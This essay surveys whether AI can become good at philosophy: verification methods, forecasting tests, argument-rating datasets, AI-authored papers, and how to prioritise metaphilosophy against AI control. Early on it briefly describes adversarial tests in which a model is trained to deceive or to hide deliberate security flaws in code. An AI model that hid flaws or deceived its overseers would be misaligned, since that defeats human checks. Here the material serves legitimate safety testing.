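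The rules could be ordinary ones, such as asking whether the same argument would seem convincing if the political sides were reversed, or stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. Shulman noted that only about half of the studies in prestigious scientific journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study based on its plan, before the results exist, and he said the findings of these studies mostly do hold up. This is one of the best reasons to think a method can be easier to verify than an answer, because nobody had to know in advance which findings were true, and researchers who repeated a sample of the studies learned something about all the others.

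Shulman also wants developers to test the rules by training an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow them. If that AI failed, and an honest AI could still get true conclusions accepted, the rules would be fairly robust. He mentioned an early experiment of this kind in programming, in which researchers had GPT-4 try to hide deliberate security flaws in its code and tested procedures for keeping them out. The procedures helped but did not work perfectly. Developers could do the same with arguments by having an AI defend a claim they know to be false. They could not do it directly with a disputed moral claim, because they would not know whether the AI was lying.

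Many moral disputes contain claims that people can check. Shulman's example was the argument that society should bar women from a profession because they do not want to enter it. If they do not want to enter it, there is no need to bar them. Better reasoning about facts can settle much of an argument like this, but it leaves the disagreements that persist when people accept all the same facts.

### Three rule sets and one moral question

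Suppose developers train three AIs that differ in how much weight they give to intuitive judgements about particular cases. Each AI forecasts 1,000 events, and the developers score it by the average squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

They also ask each AI to compare two populations with invented welfare scores. The small one has 10 billion people with very good lives, each with a welfare of 80. The large one has a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1.

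| AI | Weight on judgements about cases | Forecasting score | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low, with a preference for simple principles | 0.160 | The large one |
| B | High | 0.190 | The small one |
| C | Moderate | 0.158 | Neither |

A adds up welfare, which gives 800 billion for the small population and a trillion for the large one. B's judgement fits a theory on which a life adds value only if its welfare is above some critical level. If that level is 5, the small population is worth 750 billion and the large one is worth minus 4 trillion. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that the best possible future according to one of these theories might have about 1% of the achievable value according to the other, or might be worse than nothing.

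The test gives developers some reason to distrust B. If chance typically changes the difference between two scores by about 0.005, B's deficit of 0.03 is too large to be luck. How much this matters for ethics depends on why B did badly. If it overestimated vivid risks such as plane crashes, the same habit might make it neglect numbers of people too large to imagine, so its poor forecasts would be evidence against its moral judgement. If it was only bad at predicting inflation, its forecasts probably would not be evidence of that kind.

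The test does not distinguish between A and C, whose scores differ by only 0.002. Developers could ask 100 times as many questions, which would reduce the effect of chance tenfold and might show that C is slightly better. But they could then copy C and add a rule to prefer the larger total of welfare in questions about population. The copy would choose the large population but make the same forecasts as C, so no number of forecasts could distinguish the two.

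Shulman required the set of rules to be small and simple to prevent something like this, since a huge set could merely list the answers. This would favour C over the copy, because C has one rule fewer. That is reasonable if the right way to reason about value is the same as the right way to reason about everything else. But if ethics needs a rule of its own, the requirement would exclude the correct method.

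So the plan depends on good reasoning carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Suppose C answers 90% of checkable yes-or-no questions correctly, and there is a 50% chance that this skill carries over to ethics. Suppose also that if it doesn't, C does no better than chance there. C's expected accuracy in ethics is then 70%. If further training brought C to 100% on checkable questions, its expected accuracy in ethics would rise only to 75%. To raise it further, developers would need more reason to believe that the skill carries over.

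Bentham's Bulldog accepts that skill at checkable reasoning might not carry over to philosophy. Reasoning about checkable matters may be mostly a search for simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require the right starting intuitions. He hopes that the training that makes an AI superintelligent would also give it generally accurate intuitions, without human biases such as the neglect of scale. If an AI that reasons superbly everywhere else is still bad at philosophy, he finds it hard to see what could assure anyone that its answers are right. The lack of another assurance is a good reason to try the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed. Reliability where answers can be checked may not extend to where they can't, just as a mercury thermometer that is perfect between 0 and 100°C is useless at 400°C because mercury boils at about 357°C.

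Developers can get some evidence of whether the skill carries over by testing rules in several subjects. Rules that perform best in medicine, history, law and physics are more likely to perform best in a new subject than rules that do so only in physics. Developers could also include philosophical cases on which nearly everyone agrees. In June 2026 Dai discussed with Forethought whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. A persistent lag would suggest that the skill does not carry over by itself, although choosing better rules might still reduce the lag.

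### Questions from 1900

Shulman suggested a harder check that comes closer to philosophy. An AI given only the information available in 1900 could try to forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. The evidence at the time did not settle such questions, so the AI would have to use judgement, and we could check its forecasts against what we now know. Forethought also recommends training models only on old data to test their long-range forecasts. Developers would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, because a correct answer is not evidence of good judgement if the AI has already seen it.

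The most useful test questions would be ones that were still partly philosophical in 1900. Some scientists and philosophers then doubted that atoms were real, and many thought physical space had to obey Euclid's geometry. A set of rules that led an AI to the right view on both questions, from the evidence and arguments of the time, would have passed a test very like doing philosophy.

These questions are not a random sample, however. We can grade them because they turned out to have answers that people could check. Questions that are still open a century later may be open because they differ from the ones we can grade, and the test would tell us least about the open ones.

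This would be even harder to do for ethics. Developers could give an AI only writings from before 1800 and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. But we would be grading it by our own moral opinions, as people in 1800 would have graded it by theirs, so an AI that had anticipated the moral opinions of 2200 might fail.

### Recognising a superhuman philosopher

Before we hand important decisions to AIs, Bentham's Bulldog would like researchers to survey professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better than the best humans, and to build benchmarks for philosophy. The AIs should also have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company. Running a company is a good test of judgement and honesty, but a company can make excellent decisions without anyone settling a question in ethics. The survey and the benchmarks depend on human graders or on answers that humans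 already accept. They could show that an AI had overtaken the best philosophers, but they would be much less useful for choosing between two AIs that had both done so.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers how people would know that what an AI values after reflection is objectively valuable, and not just something the AI happens to endorse. He suggests asking the AI, once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. This is reasonable, but the AI's reply cannot provide that assurance. He accepts that the worry about reflection going wrong depends on whether people can verify that an AI is doing good philosophy, which he and Moorhouse also discussed in the September interview.

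Good criticism is probably the easiest part of philosophy to recognise. When Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in Frege's system, Frege did not need to trust Russell, or be as good a logician, to see that he was right. Philosophers could ask an AI to find mistakes in their published papers and count how often they agree that the mistakes are real. An AI that did this far better than any human colleague would have shown a philosophical ability that people can check. This would not show that its own theories were right, because finding what is wrong with a theory of value is different from finding the correct one.

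One reader of *Can AI do philosophy?* predicted that a superintelligent AI would tell us there are no objective moral facts, and that philosophers would refuse to believe it. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured moral realism, so many would have to change their minds. They might refuse out of stubbornness, but they might also reasonably treat the conclusion as evidence that the AI had gone wrong, as they would if it told them that the Earth was flat. Its record on forecasts and its agreement with other AIs would give them some reason to believe it, but they would have a much better reason if it could show them a mistake in their own arguments.

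## Could AI become good at philosophy without anyone understanding how philosophy works?

The ladder and Shulman's plan both assume that people will have to work at making AI good at philosophy, but that may not be necessary. If philosophical skill comes with general ability, companies will produce it just by building more capable AIs, and nobody will have to solve metaphilosophy. There is now some evidence about whether this is happening. By late 2026, AI had settled many open questions in mathematics and was helping to write a noticeable share of published philosophy, but it had not clearly answered a philosophical question.

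### Competence by default

Evolution did not select for philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, people who got Newcomb's problem right were no more likely to pass on their genes. Natural selection favoured a general ability to reason because it helped people survive and reproduce, and that ability also worked on philosophical questions. Similarly, an AI that learns to be excellent at science, programming and planning might become excellent at philosophy. Developers also have an advantage over evolution, because they want AIs that think clearly about important subjects and they can train for something close to that.

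The argument depends on the claim that people already know some things they cannot check. Bentham's Bulldog's examples are that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with a false appearance of age. No observation could rule out the alternatives, but almost nobody takes them seriously. One reply is that philosophical truths may be partly about us. If right actions are the ones we would approve of after careful reflection, that would explain why we have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this cannot explain everything people know, since whether God exists does not depend on anybody's attitudes. And if ethics does depend on human attitudes, an AI could learn about it by studying people.

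But nearly everyone gets these easy cases right, including people who have never studied philosophy. On harder questions, the PhilPapers survey found that trained philosophers with the same ability are divided, so an AI that acquired it might just join one side. Evolution has also produced many intelligent animals, but humans are the only species known to do philosophy, and nobody would be discussing this question if no species did. So selection for general ability can produce philosophers, but we can't tell how often it would.

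More ability might still help a lot. Philosophers work mostly by thinking, so an AI would not have to wait for experiments, and Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to speed up more than fields that depend on the physical world. An AI might work through centuries of argument in a few weeks. Whether that would settle anything depends on whether philosophers disagree because they have not thought for long enough or because they start from different assumptions.

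Some philosophical abilities may also depend on being conscious. An AI that has never felt pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs trained on human writing pick up human intuitions, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If that is not enough, people could build conscious AIs and ask them. The first reply is convincing for familiar cases, but less so for cases nobody has written about. The second would require people to know which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions they were hoping to hand over to AI.

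Williamson's anti-exceptionalism supports the optimists by a different route. If philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other, an AI that can do physics, linguistics and economics should also be able to do philosophy, without a separate project to make it philosophical. But the sciences differ from each other in ways that matter a lot for AI. An AI can attempt a million proofs overnight and find out which ones work, but it cannot complete a ten-year study of elephants overnight. So even if philosophy is no more unusual than ecology, AI might still master it late.

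### Dai's three-part model

The trolley problem illustrates the three parts of philosophical reasoning that Dai described in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state. In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer it away from five people and towards one. Most people think the driver may do this. Judith Jarvis Thomson later imagined a bystander who can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think pushing him is wrong.

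Thomson proposed the bridge case, which she had to find among countless possible variations on Foot's case. Her readers evaluated it by asking whether it refuted the view that only the number of deaths matters. Many of them also came to expect that any simple principle about killing would fail in some variation of the story, and began to look for that variation. Journals contain the new cases and the arguments about them, but not this change in what philosophers expected.

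Dai thought a machine might learn evaluation fairly easily from examples, but he doubted it could learn the other two parts, since examples of people proposing new ideas are scarce and nobody can observe the hidden state. Copying philosophers' published work might therefore produce an AI that argues like them but doesn't develop as they do. A reader of an essay by Carlsmith also worried that AIs trained on the best human philosophy might inherit its present deadlock and never get past it.

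These objections apply mainly to AIs that learn by imitation. Many recent models also learn by trial and error. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful ones. The model supplies its own examples, so the scarcity of human ones matters less. It also writes out its reasoning, which can partly substitute for the hidden state. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, makes a similar point against sceptics who think that AIs get all their abilities from the texts they first learned from. He adds that nobody has yet specialised these systems for original philosophical work.

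This weakens both of Dai's reasons for pessimism, but it makes success depend almost entirely on evaluation. A program can check a proof or run code. If no program can tell whether a philosophical attempt succeeded, another judge has to, and the AI will learn to produce whatever that judge prefers. This is also why Dai worries that philosophy will lag behind science. Abilities with checkable results improve first, so a civilisation could get powerful technology from its AIs well before it gets good advice on how to use that technology.

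Dai also described philosophy as the way people cope with situations unlike any they have met. Many people feel confused and stop to think when asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. He thought machine-learning systems tended instead to extrapolate essentially at random.

One commenter thought ordinary probability could explain the feeling of confusion. Suppose a person starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and the coin then lands heads 1,000 times in a row. Their estimate of the chance of tails falls to about 0.1%. If the next toss is tails, that estimate doubles, and the standard deviation of their belief about the coin grows by about 40%. They are now less certain than before, so it makes sense to explore before betting again. This explains surprise well, and a machine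 could certainly do it. But the person always knew that the coin could land tails, whereas someone who wonders whether a perfect digital copy of them would be them may not have any hypothesis they understand well enough to give a probability.

### Can AI judge an argument?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) provide the most careful test of evaluation in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which they made public in July 2026. It covers "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method, but on which people can still make progress by debating. The researchers thought that people agree more easily about an argument than about a conclusion, especially when the argument responds to something specific. For example, if Alice defends utilitarianism, Bob might object that it has trouble with infinite amounts of wellbeing. His objection is hard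 to dispute, but it hardly matters if Alice was discussing only finite cases, and people can see this whether or not they are utilitarians.

The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. People rated each critique from 0 to 1 for how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, and how good it is overall. They also noted whether it kept to a single issue. A short example took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Six people contributed 1,458 ratings, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the critiques. When two raters disagreed strongly, they discussed the example and could add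 a new rating alongside the old one.

One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers, following Hume, think nobody can do:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. A historian who writes that some people believed the Earth was flat has not said that it is flat. According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three people rated both critiques, and the table also shows how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rated the mistaken one.

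| Rating | First premise: human raters | First premise: Claude Opus 4 | Second premise: human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

The model correctly identified the first premise as describing a belief. After little reasoning, it wrongly concluded that the premise "smuggles in" moral content anyway and gave the critique nearly full marks. This was one of its largest errors in the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues thought it was fairly typical of how models fail.

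Their main score compares how a model and a human rater rank critiques of the same position. For every pair that the model puts in the wrong order, the error is the difference between the two human ratings. The score averages these errors over all pairs for a position, then over all positions. Suppose the human ratings of three critiques are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model swaps the top two. It makes one error of 0.4 in three comparisons, so it scores 0.4/3, or about 0.13. A model that answered at random would get each comparison wrong half the time and score (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/6, or 0.30, on average.

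On this measure GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 0.080 against Cooper's ratings, while random answers scored 0.173. If random answers get half the comparisons wrong, GPT-5 got about 23% wrong, with larger differences counting for more. More capable models generally did better, as we would expect if the argument for competence by default is right.

Models that can "think" at length before answering have improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but on this dataset extra thinking gave little consistent help. Cooper and colleagues guess that the skill does not carry over. Developers train models to think at length by rewarding them on tasks with checkable answers, and methods that work there, such as trying a calculation in several ways, may not help a model notice that a premise only reports a belief.

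Another possible explanation is that the models had some ability they were not using by default. When the instructions included worked examples, the models reasoned much more thoroughly and avoided some of their failures, though not all. An unused ability would be easier to fix than a missing one, but somebody would still have to look for it.

These scores may overstate or understate the models' ability. Most critiques by models are weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising style, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. But they also deliberately included critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, so the set contains many cases that were hard for the models of the time. The tested models are from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable, so GPT-5's score is probably best treated as a lower bound for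 current models. The dataset also measures agreement with a few thoughtful people, mainly Cooper, so an AI that reasoned better than she does would lose marks wherever it disagreed with her.

### Training on an AI's own judgement

If AIs can judge arguments reasonably well, developers can try using those judgements as the reward in training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes such an experiment on moral arguments, using a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The model wrote eight answers to each question in the role of a philosophical scholar. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers for logic, rhetoric, treatment of other views, and overall quality. It saw each pair in both orders, making 56 judgements per question. Its overall preferences became the reward.

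The order matters because AI judges often favour the first or last answer they see. If the model's preference changed when the order changed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. This removes one kind of bias, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer answer, for example, would choose the same one in either order. Training made the models "decisive but pliable", as the subtitle puts it. They became more willing to take a side, but were also easy to talk out of it. A person who changed in this way after an ethics course would not have become a better philosopher.

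This was a small model, and a stronger one might do better as its own judge. But AI judges also differ from people in other subjects where nobody can check the answer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge favoured fiction that models had written with extra reasoning, while human readers chose it no more often than chance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, collected 3,563 rated peer reviews and argued that when an AI judge calls a review analytical and a human committee calls one high quality, they are judging different things. Neither study was about philosophy, but they suggest that an AI could keep improving by an AI judge's standards for a long time without people noticing any improvement. People would then have to decide whose standards were wrong.

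### Can AI write philosophy that philosophers value?

The earliest tests measured whether AI could pass for a philosopher. Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, describes an experiment with OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. With the philosopher Daniel Dennett's permission, Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained it further on most of Dennett's work, then put ten philosophical questions to both. Shown Dennett's answer mixed with four from the model, people tried to pick out his. Experts on his work chose correctly about half the time, compared with one in five by guessing. That is impressive for a model that couldn't reliably do arithmetic, but the experiment measured how well it could imitate Dennett after training on philosophy he had already done.

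*A moral Turing test* (2026) applied a similar idea to moral reasoning. People read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. Overall, they did not prefer one source to the other. So an AI can justify a moral choice about as acceptably as an ordinary person can. But ordinary people disagree about many moral choices, so matching them is weak evidence that the justifications are good.

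A three-year study by Yibo Meng, a researcher at Tsinghua University, and three colleagues comes closer to expert judgement. They repeatedly interviewed 16 philosophy scholars about AI's role in philosophical discussion, and had them rate philosophical answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Weinberg (2026) summarised the study in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* on Daily Nous, the philosophy news site he edits.

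In the interviews, the scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and then criticised it on more principled grounds. They increasingly recognised its formal competence, but also defined more sharply what they counted as real philosophical thinking, which they connected with embodied experience, responsibility and a willingness to question one's own concepts. In the blind ratings, however, they credited the AI answers with kinds of originality that people normally associate with human philosophers.

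Weinberg thinks the scholars may have been moving the goalposts, or the study may have led them to think harder about what philosophy involves, as Meng and colleagues suggest. He suspects a bit of both. The scholars' criticisms could be right even though they noticed nothing missing in the blind test, since an answer can look original to a reader who has not met the idea before. But if experts cannot detect the lack of embodied experience in the writing, it is hard to see how that lack makes the arguments worse. Because the study had 16 participants and AI changed quickly over the three years, it is better evidence about philosophers' attitudes than about AI.

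A stronger test came when the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, published by Daily Nous in August 2026, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explained that he supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the writing, while Claude did the rest. He compared his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" working with a doctoral student.

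The article shows that AI can do much of the work of writing a paper publishable in a leading journal. In terms of Dai's model, Goldstein proposed the main idea and evaluated the drafts, while Claude proposed many of the smaller moves that turn an idea into an argument. Doctoral students often begin this way and later have ideas of their own. The collaboration did not test whether Claude could have found a thesis worth defending.

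Many other philosophers use AI less openly. In the Daily Nous guest post *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), the philosopher Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Noichl notes that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. It measures use rather than quality, and might include a paper in which an AI polished a few paragraphs. The estimate is compatible with Noichl's earlier argument, in AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, that the language models then foreseeable would not produce interesting philosophy by themselves but could help people find their way around the subject.

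Publication is also becoming a weaker test. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some philosophy journals and that referees have used AI to write their reports. If one AI writes a paper and another recommends it, acceptance is weak evidence of what philosophers think.

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) gives a reason to treat AI-written papers differently even when the text is identical. Nobody has time to study every argument, so readers rely on evidence about which ones deserve attention, and an expert's choice to write something is such evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of experts' papers and 5% of AI papers are worth reading, and readers who skim the papers approve 80% of the good ones and 20% of the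 bad ones. An approved paper then has a 63% chance of being good if an expert wrote it and a 17% chance if an AI did. This is a sound reason to read the expert's paper first, but it is not evidence that AI cannot do good philosophy, and it would weaken if the share of good AI papers rose.

Efforts to measure that share more directly are recent. Weinberg's overview mentions a new study of AI's philosophical skills and a writing contest, both from September 2026. The contest, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, was organised by the philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley and funded by Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three primarily AI-generated essays on any philosophical topic, each with a report on how they had produced it. A committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will award $6,000 for the three best essays and another $5,000 for creative methods. Entries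 closed on 31 October, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

The results of the AI Philosophy Competition will show how good excellent judges think AI essays can be when people try hard to get the best out of the models, which differs from what AIs do by default. A commenter on the *AI Philosophy Competition* announcement asked whether the winning methods would just be patches that AI companies will soon make anyway. If so, they would be early evidence that AI will become good at philosophy by default. If the winners need elaborate guidance from philosophers, that would be evidence against it, though the next generation of models might not need that guidance.

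One AI agent tried to enter the contest by itself. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from a program calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but could not submit it because the rules required a human "custodian" to supply a real name and email address, and Clips had failed to find one. When Weinberg asked for its objection, it replied that the contest could show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg found the argument muddy, and wondered at one point whether someone was playing a trick on him. The objection is partly reasonable, because people will choose which essays to enter, so the judges will see a selected sample. But Clips did not make this point clearly, and uploading an essay does not change what is in it. Its argument resembles a promising student's first draft, which fits Bentham's Bulldog's ranking of current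 models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

### The contrast with mathematics

Ranking AI against students would make little sense in mathematics now. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on hundreds of open problems. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of computing (Weinberg 2026, *Those OpenAI Math Results*). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thought the papers were "so horribly written" that nobody could read them without an AI's help, but that they contained plenty to learn from.

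A journal would reject a badly written philosophy paper, and probably nobody would ever know whether it contained anything good. In mathematics, bad writing is only an inconvenience, because a proof is either correct or not, and readers can find and agree on a mistake such as a plus that should be a minus. AI-written philosophy mostly reads well enough to pass blind tests, but there is no agreed way to find out whether it is right.

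When results can be checked, people can also recognise advances that are small or strange. Multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a technique that needs only 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to do it with 48, using complex numbers. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the school method, without knowing how the system found them. People would disagree about whether an equally small change to a theory of justice was an improvement.

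Strohmaier, who works on both philosophy and AI at the University of Cambridge, wrote in October 2026 that there were no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem. He also thinks the sceptics have a point about quality, since models tend to dwell on minor technical matters. He is still optimistic, because a question in metaphysics may depend on the theory of meaning, the theory of knowledge and sometimes physics, and few people can follow all of these at once. AI agents could search the whole literature for relevant claims, translate published theories into exact form, and look for thousands of counterexamples.

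Such a system could probably find results like Church's short formula against Ayer's test for meaningful sentences, and a computer can confirm that the formula works. Strohmaier expects the first successes in formal subjects such as decision theory, formal epistemology and the parts of metaphysics that people have already written as axioms. Success here would count as progress on a question, unlike writing a good essay or rating someone else's argument well. Most of that progress would come from refuting theories, however. Surviving a million attempted counterexamples would show that a theory is consistent and fits the cases people care about, but two incompatible theories could both do that.

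Strohmaier's proposal for the rest of philosophy is more modest. AIs would carry out reflective equilibrium on a huge scale, exploring thousands of ways to reconcile the judgements that philosophers have recorded and finding out which positions can be part of a stable overall view. This could rule out many positions and make the remaining choices much clearer, but it might well leave several viable positions.

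*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a system, a prototype called Pensatura that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It divides a question among many AI tasks that look up sources, construct arguments and raise objections. It then stores every argument with its premises, a claim about how they support the conclusion, and any objections to that claim, so that later inquiries can build on the result. When the system can put an argument into exact form, it uses Lean, a proof-checking language that mathematicians use, to check whether the conclusion follows.

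Pensatura starts with questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give to a system that helped design the tests used to assess it. It already processes about 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and Clay expects it to process hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027. He says that it is more impressive than he imagined possible in 2019, but he is judging a system he built, and there are no scores to support his opinion.

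Clay and Ontiveros started building Pensatura without a theory of philosophy. They rely on the general ability of existing models, organised in a way that resembles how careful philosophers work, and better models will presumably improve Pensatura without much further effort. But Lean can only check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Clay has asked other philosophers to help work out when people should count the philosophy that such systems produce as a success.

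## Which should people work on first when time is short?

Current AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at philosophy, and nobody knows whether that gap will close before people start leaving important decisions to AI. Time spent on metaphilosophy also takes researchers away from ethics, decision theory and keeping AI under human control. When there is a deadline, the chance of having enough answers by then matters more than the number of usable answers per researcher-year.

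### Five questions and a deadline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome requires correct answers to five questions, and that philosophers who work on them directly have a 60% chance of answering each one in time, independently of the others. Their chance of answering all five is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. If a method would settle all five, people should look for it instead as long as they have more than an 8% chance of finding it in time. With ten questions, direct work would succeed only 0.6% of the time, so looking for a method that settles all ten would be better even with a 1% chance of finding it.

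But the questions may be connected. If all five depend on whether there are moral facts, philosophers who get that right might get all five right, and those who get it wrong might get all five wrong. Direct work then has a 60% chance of answering all five, and the method has to beat that. The questions are probably only partly connected. Suppose philosophy is equally likely to be easier than it looks, with a 90% chance of success on each question, or harder, with a 30% chance. Each question still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of answering all five is 59% in the easy case and 0.2% in the hard case, which averages about 30%.

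| What a good outcome requires | How the questions are related | Chance the method has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers | Independent | 8% |
| All five answers | All easy or all hard | 30% |
| All five answers | Stand or fall together | 60% |
| Two particular answers | Independent | 36% |
| Any three answers | Independent | 68% |

The method quickly loses its advantage over direct work when people need fewer answers. If William_S was right, in reply to Dai, that a modest amount of philosophy would avoid the bad outcomes, any three answers might be enough, and direct work would then be more likely than not to succeed. Direct work also compares well if each answer is worth the same by itself. It produces three answers on average, so a method that settles all five needs a better than 60% chance of success to beat it.

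The case for working on philosophical method first is strongest when one wrong answer can undo the benefit of the right ones. This seems true of some questions. An AI with excellent ethics could still lose most of its resources if a flawed decision theory made it give in to every threat. A mistaken theory of beauty would probably do less damage.

A partial method could also help. If it raised the chance of answering each question from 60% to 80%, the chance of answering all five would rise from 8% to 33%. People can also split their time. Suppose they spend half of it looking for the partial method, and their chance on each question falls to 50% if they don't find it. Splitting their time then beats purely direct work if they have more than about a 16% chance of finding the method. For a method that settles everything, the figure is about 5%, lower than the original 8% because direct work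 remains as a fallback. Spending only half their time on the search would also lower the chance of finding the method. The loss to direct work might be small, since philosophers have already spent centuries on many of these questions and a few more years may not add much.

Dai's description of metaphilosophy as a small chance of a large return makes sense if people need many answers and the questions are mostly independent. Most people who disagree with him about priorities don't dispute the arithmetic, but think that mistakes in philosophy would do less harm than he thinks, that someone else can answer the questions later, or that other dangers will arrive first.

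### How much would the mistakes cost?

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of value. Paul Christiano, replying to Dai in another discussion, tentatively thought that the total loss from philosophical error would be modest over the next "subjective century". This is a hundred years as the thinkers experience it, which could be much less calendar time if fast AIs do most of the thinking.

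Christiano rejected an older argument that people must resolve many philosophical questions before they build AI because they will have to lock in the answers then. He accepted that some ignorance would be harmful, such as not knowing how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed, how to deal with the possibility of strange physics, or how to bargain effectively. He also accepted that AI might speed up physical technology more than philosophy, but thought Dai exaggerated the difference. He said that if he changed his mind on these points, he might become more enthusiastic about metaphilosophy as a research project.

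The two estimates are compatible if early mistakes are reversible, because people could make modest mistakes for a century and still avoid astronomical waste by correcting them afterwards. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many early mistakes would become permanent. One of Christiano's own examples is a problem for his position, because an AI that bargains badly with a rival might commit itself to terms it can never renegotiate.

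A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the damage philosophical mistakes would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, which would destroy all of the future's potential value. If they keep control, philosophical mistakes destroy a fraction *x* of that value. The expected losses are then 0.2 from losing control and 0.8*x* from bad philosophy. If a year's work removes the same share of either loss, philosophy should come first only when *x* is above 25%. At 5%, which might count as modest, work on control prevents five times as much expected loss as work on philosophy, while at 50%, work on philosophy prevents twice as much as work on control.

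Neglect could change which work should come first. If a year of work in a nearly empty field removed five times as large a share of the loss, philosophy would break even at 5%. But a field can be empty because it is hard to make progress in, and the lack of results so far is weak evidence about whether this one is hard or just overlooked.

Christiano was more confident that metaphilosophy and the control of AI are separate problems, and that worries about the first should not dampen his enthusiasm for working on the second. Dai replied that he had not meant to discourage him and knew of no other approach on which Christiano could spend his time more productively. He objected to researchers who assume that people have well-defined values and merely pursue them imperfectly, or who give policymakers the wrong impression by not mentioning the further difficulties. The two agreed that Christiano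 should do this work but disagreed about how much it would achieve.

### Leaving the questions until later

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described four people in AI safety. Two of them, A and B, had reasons to think the problem would largely resolve on its own.

Person A, who would leave philosophy to digital copies of human minds, was fairly confident that the first developer of human-level AI would gain a big enough lead to make these copies, provided its AI was aligned. Another participant in Dai's discussion with Christiano argued that with a black-box AI of this kind, the philosophy can be done after the AI is built. The urgent research would then be finding a form for the AI's goals that could accommodate discoveries nobody can predict.

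A's plan also requires that the developer has the lead, the AI is aligned, and copying minds is fast enough. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of holding, the plan has about a 34% chance of working. If several developers stay nearly level, none of them may feel able to wait while the copies think.

Person B had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. One reader asked Dai to get hold of the idea, even as "a pile of crappy notes-to-self". That was a sensible request, because nobody else can judge the idea until it is written down. If B is right, writing it down would be one of the easiest contributions anyone could make.

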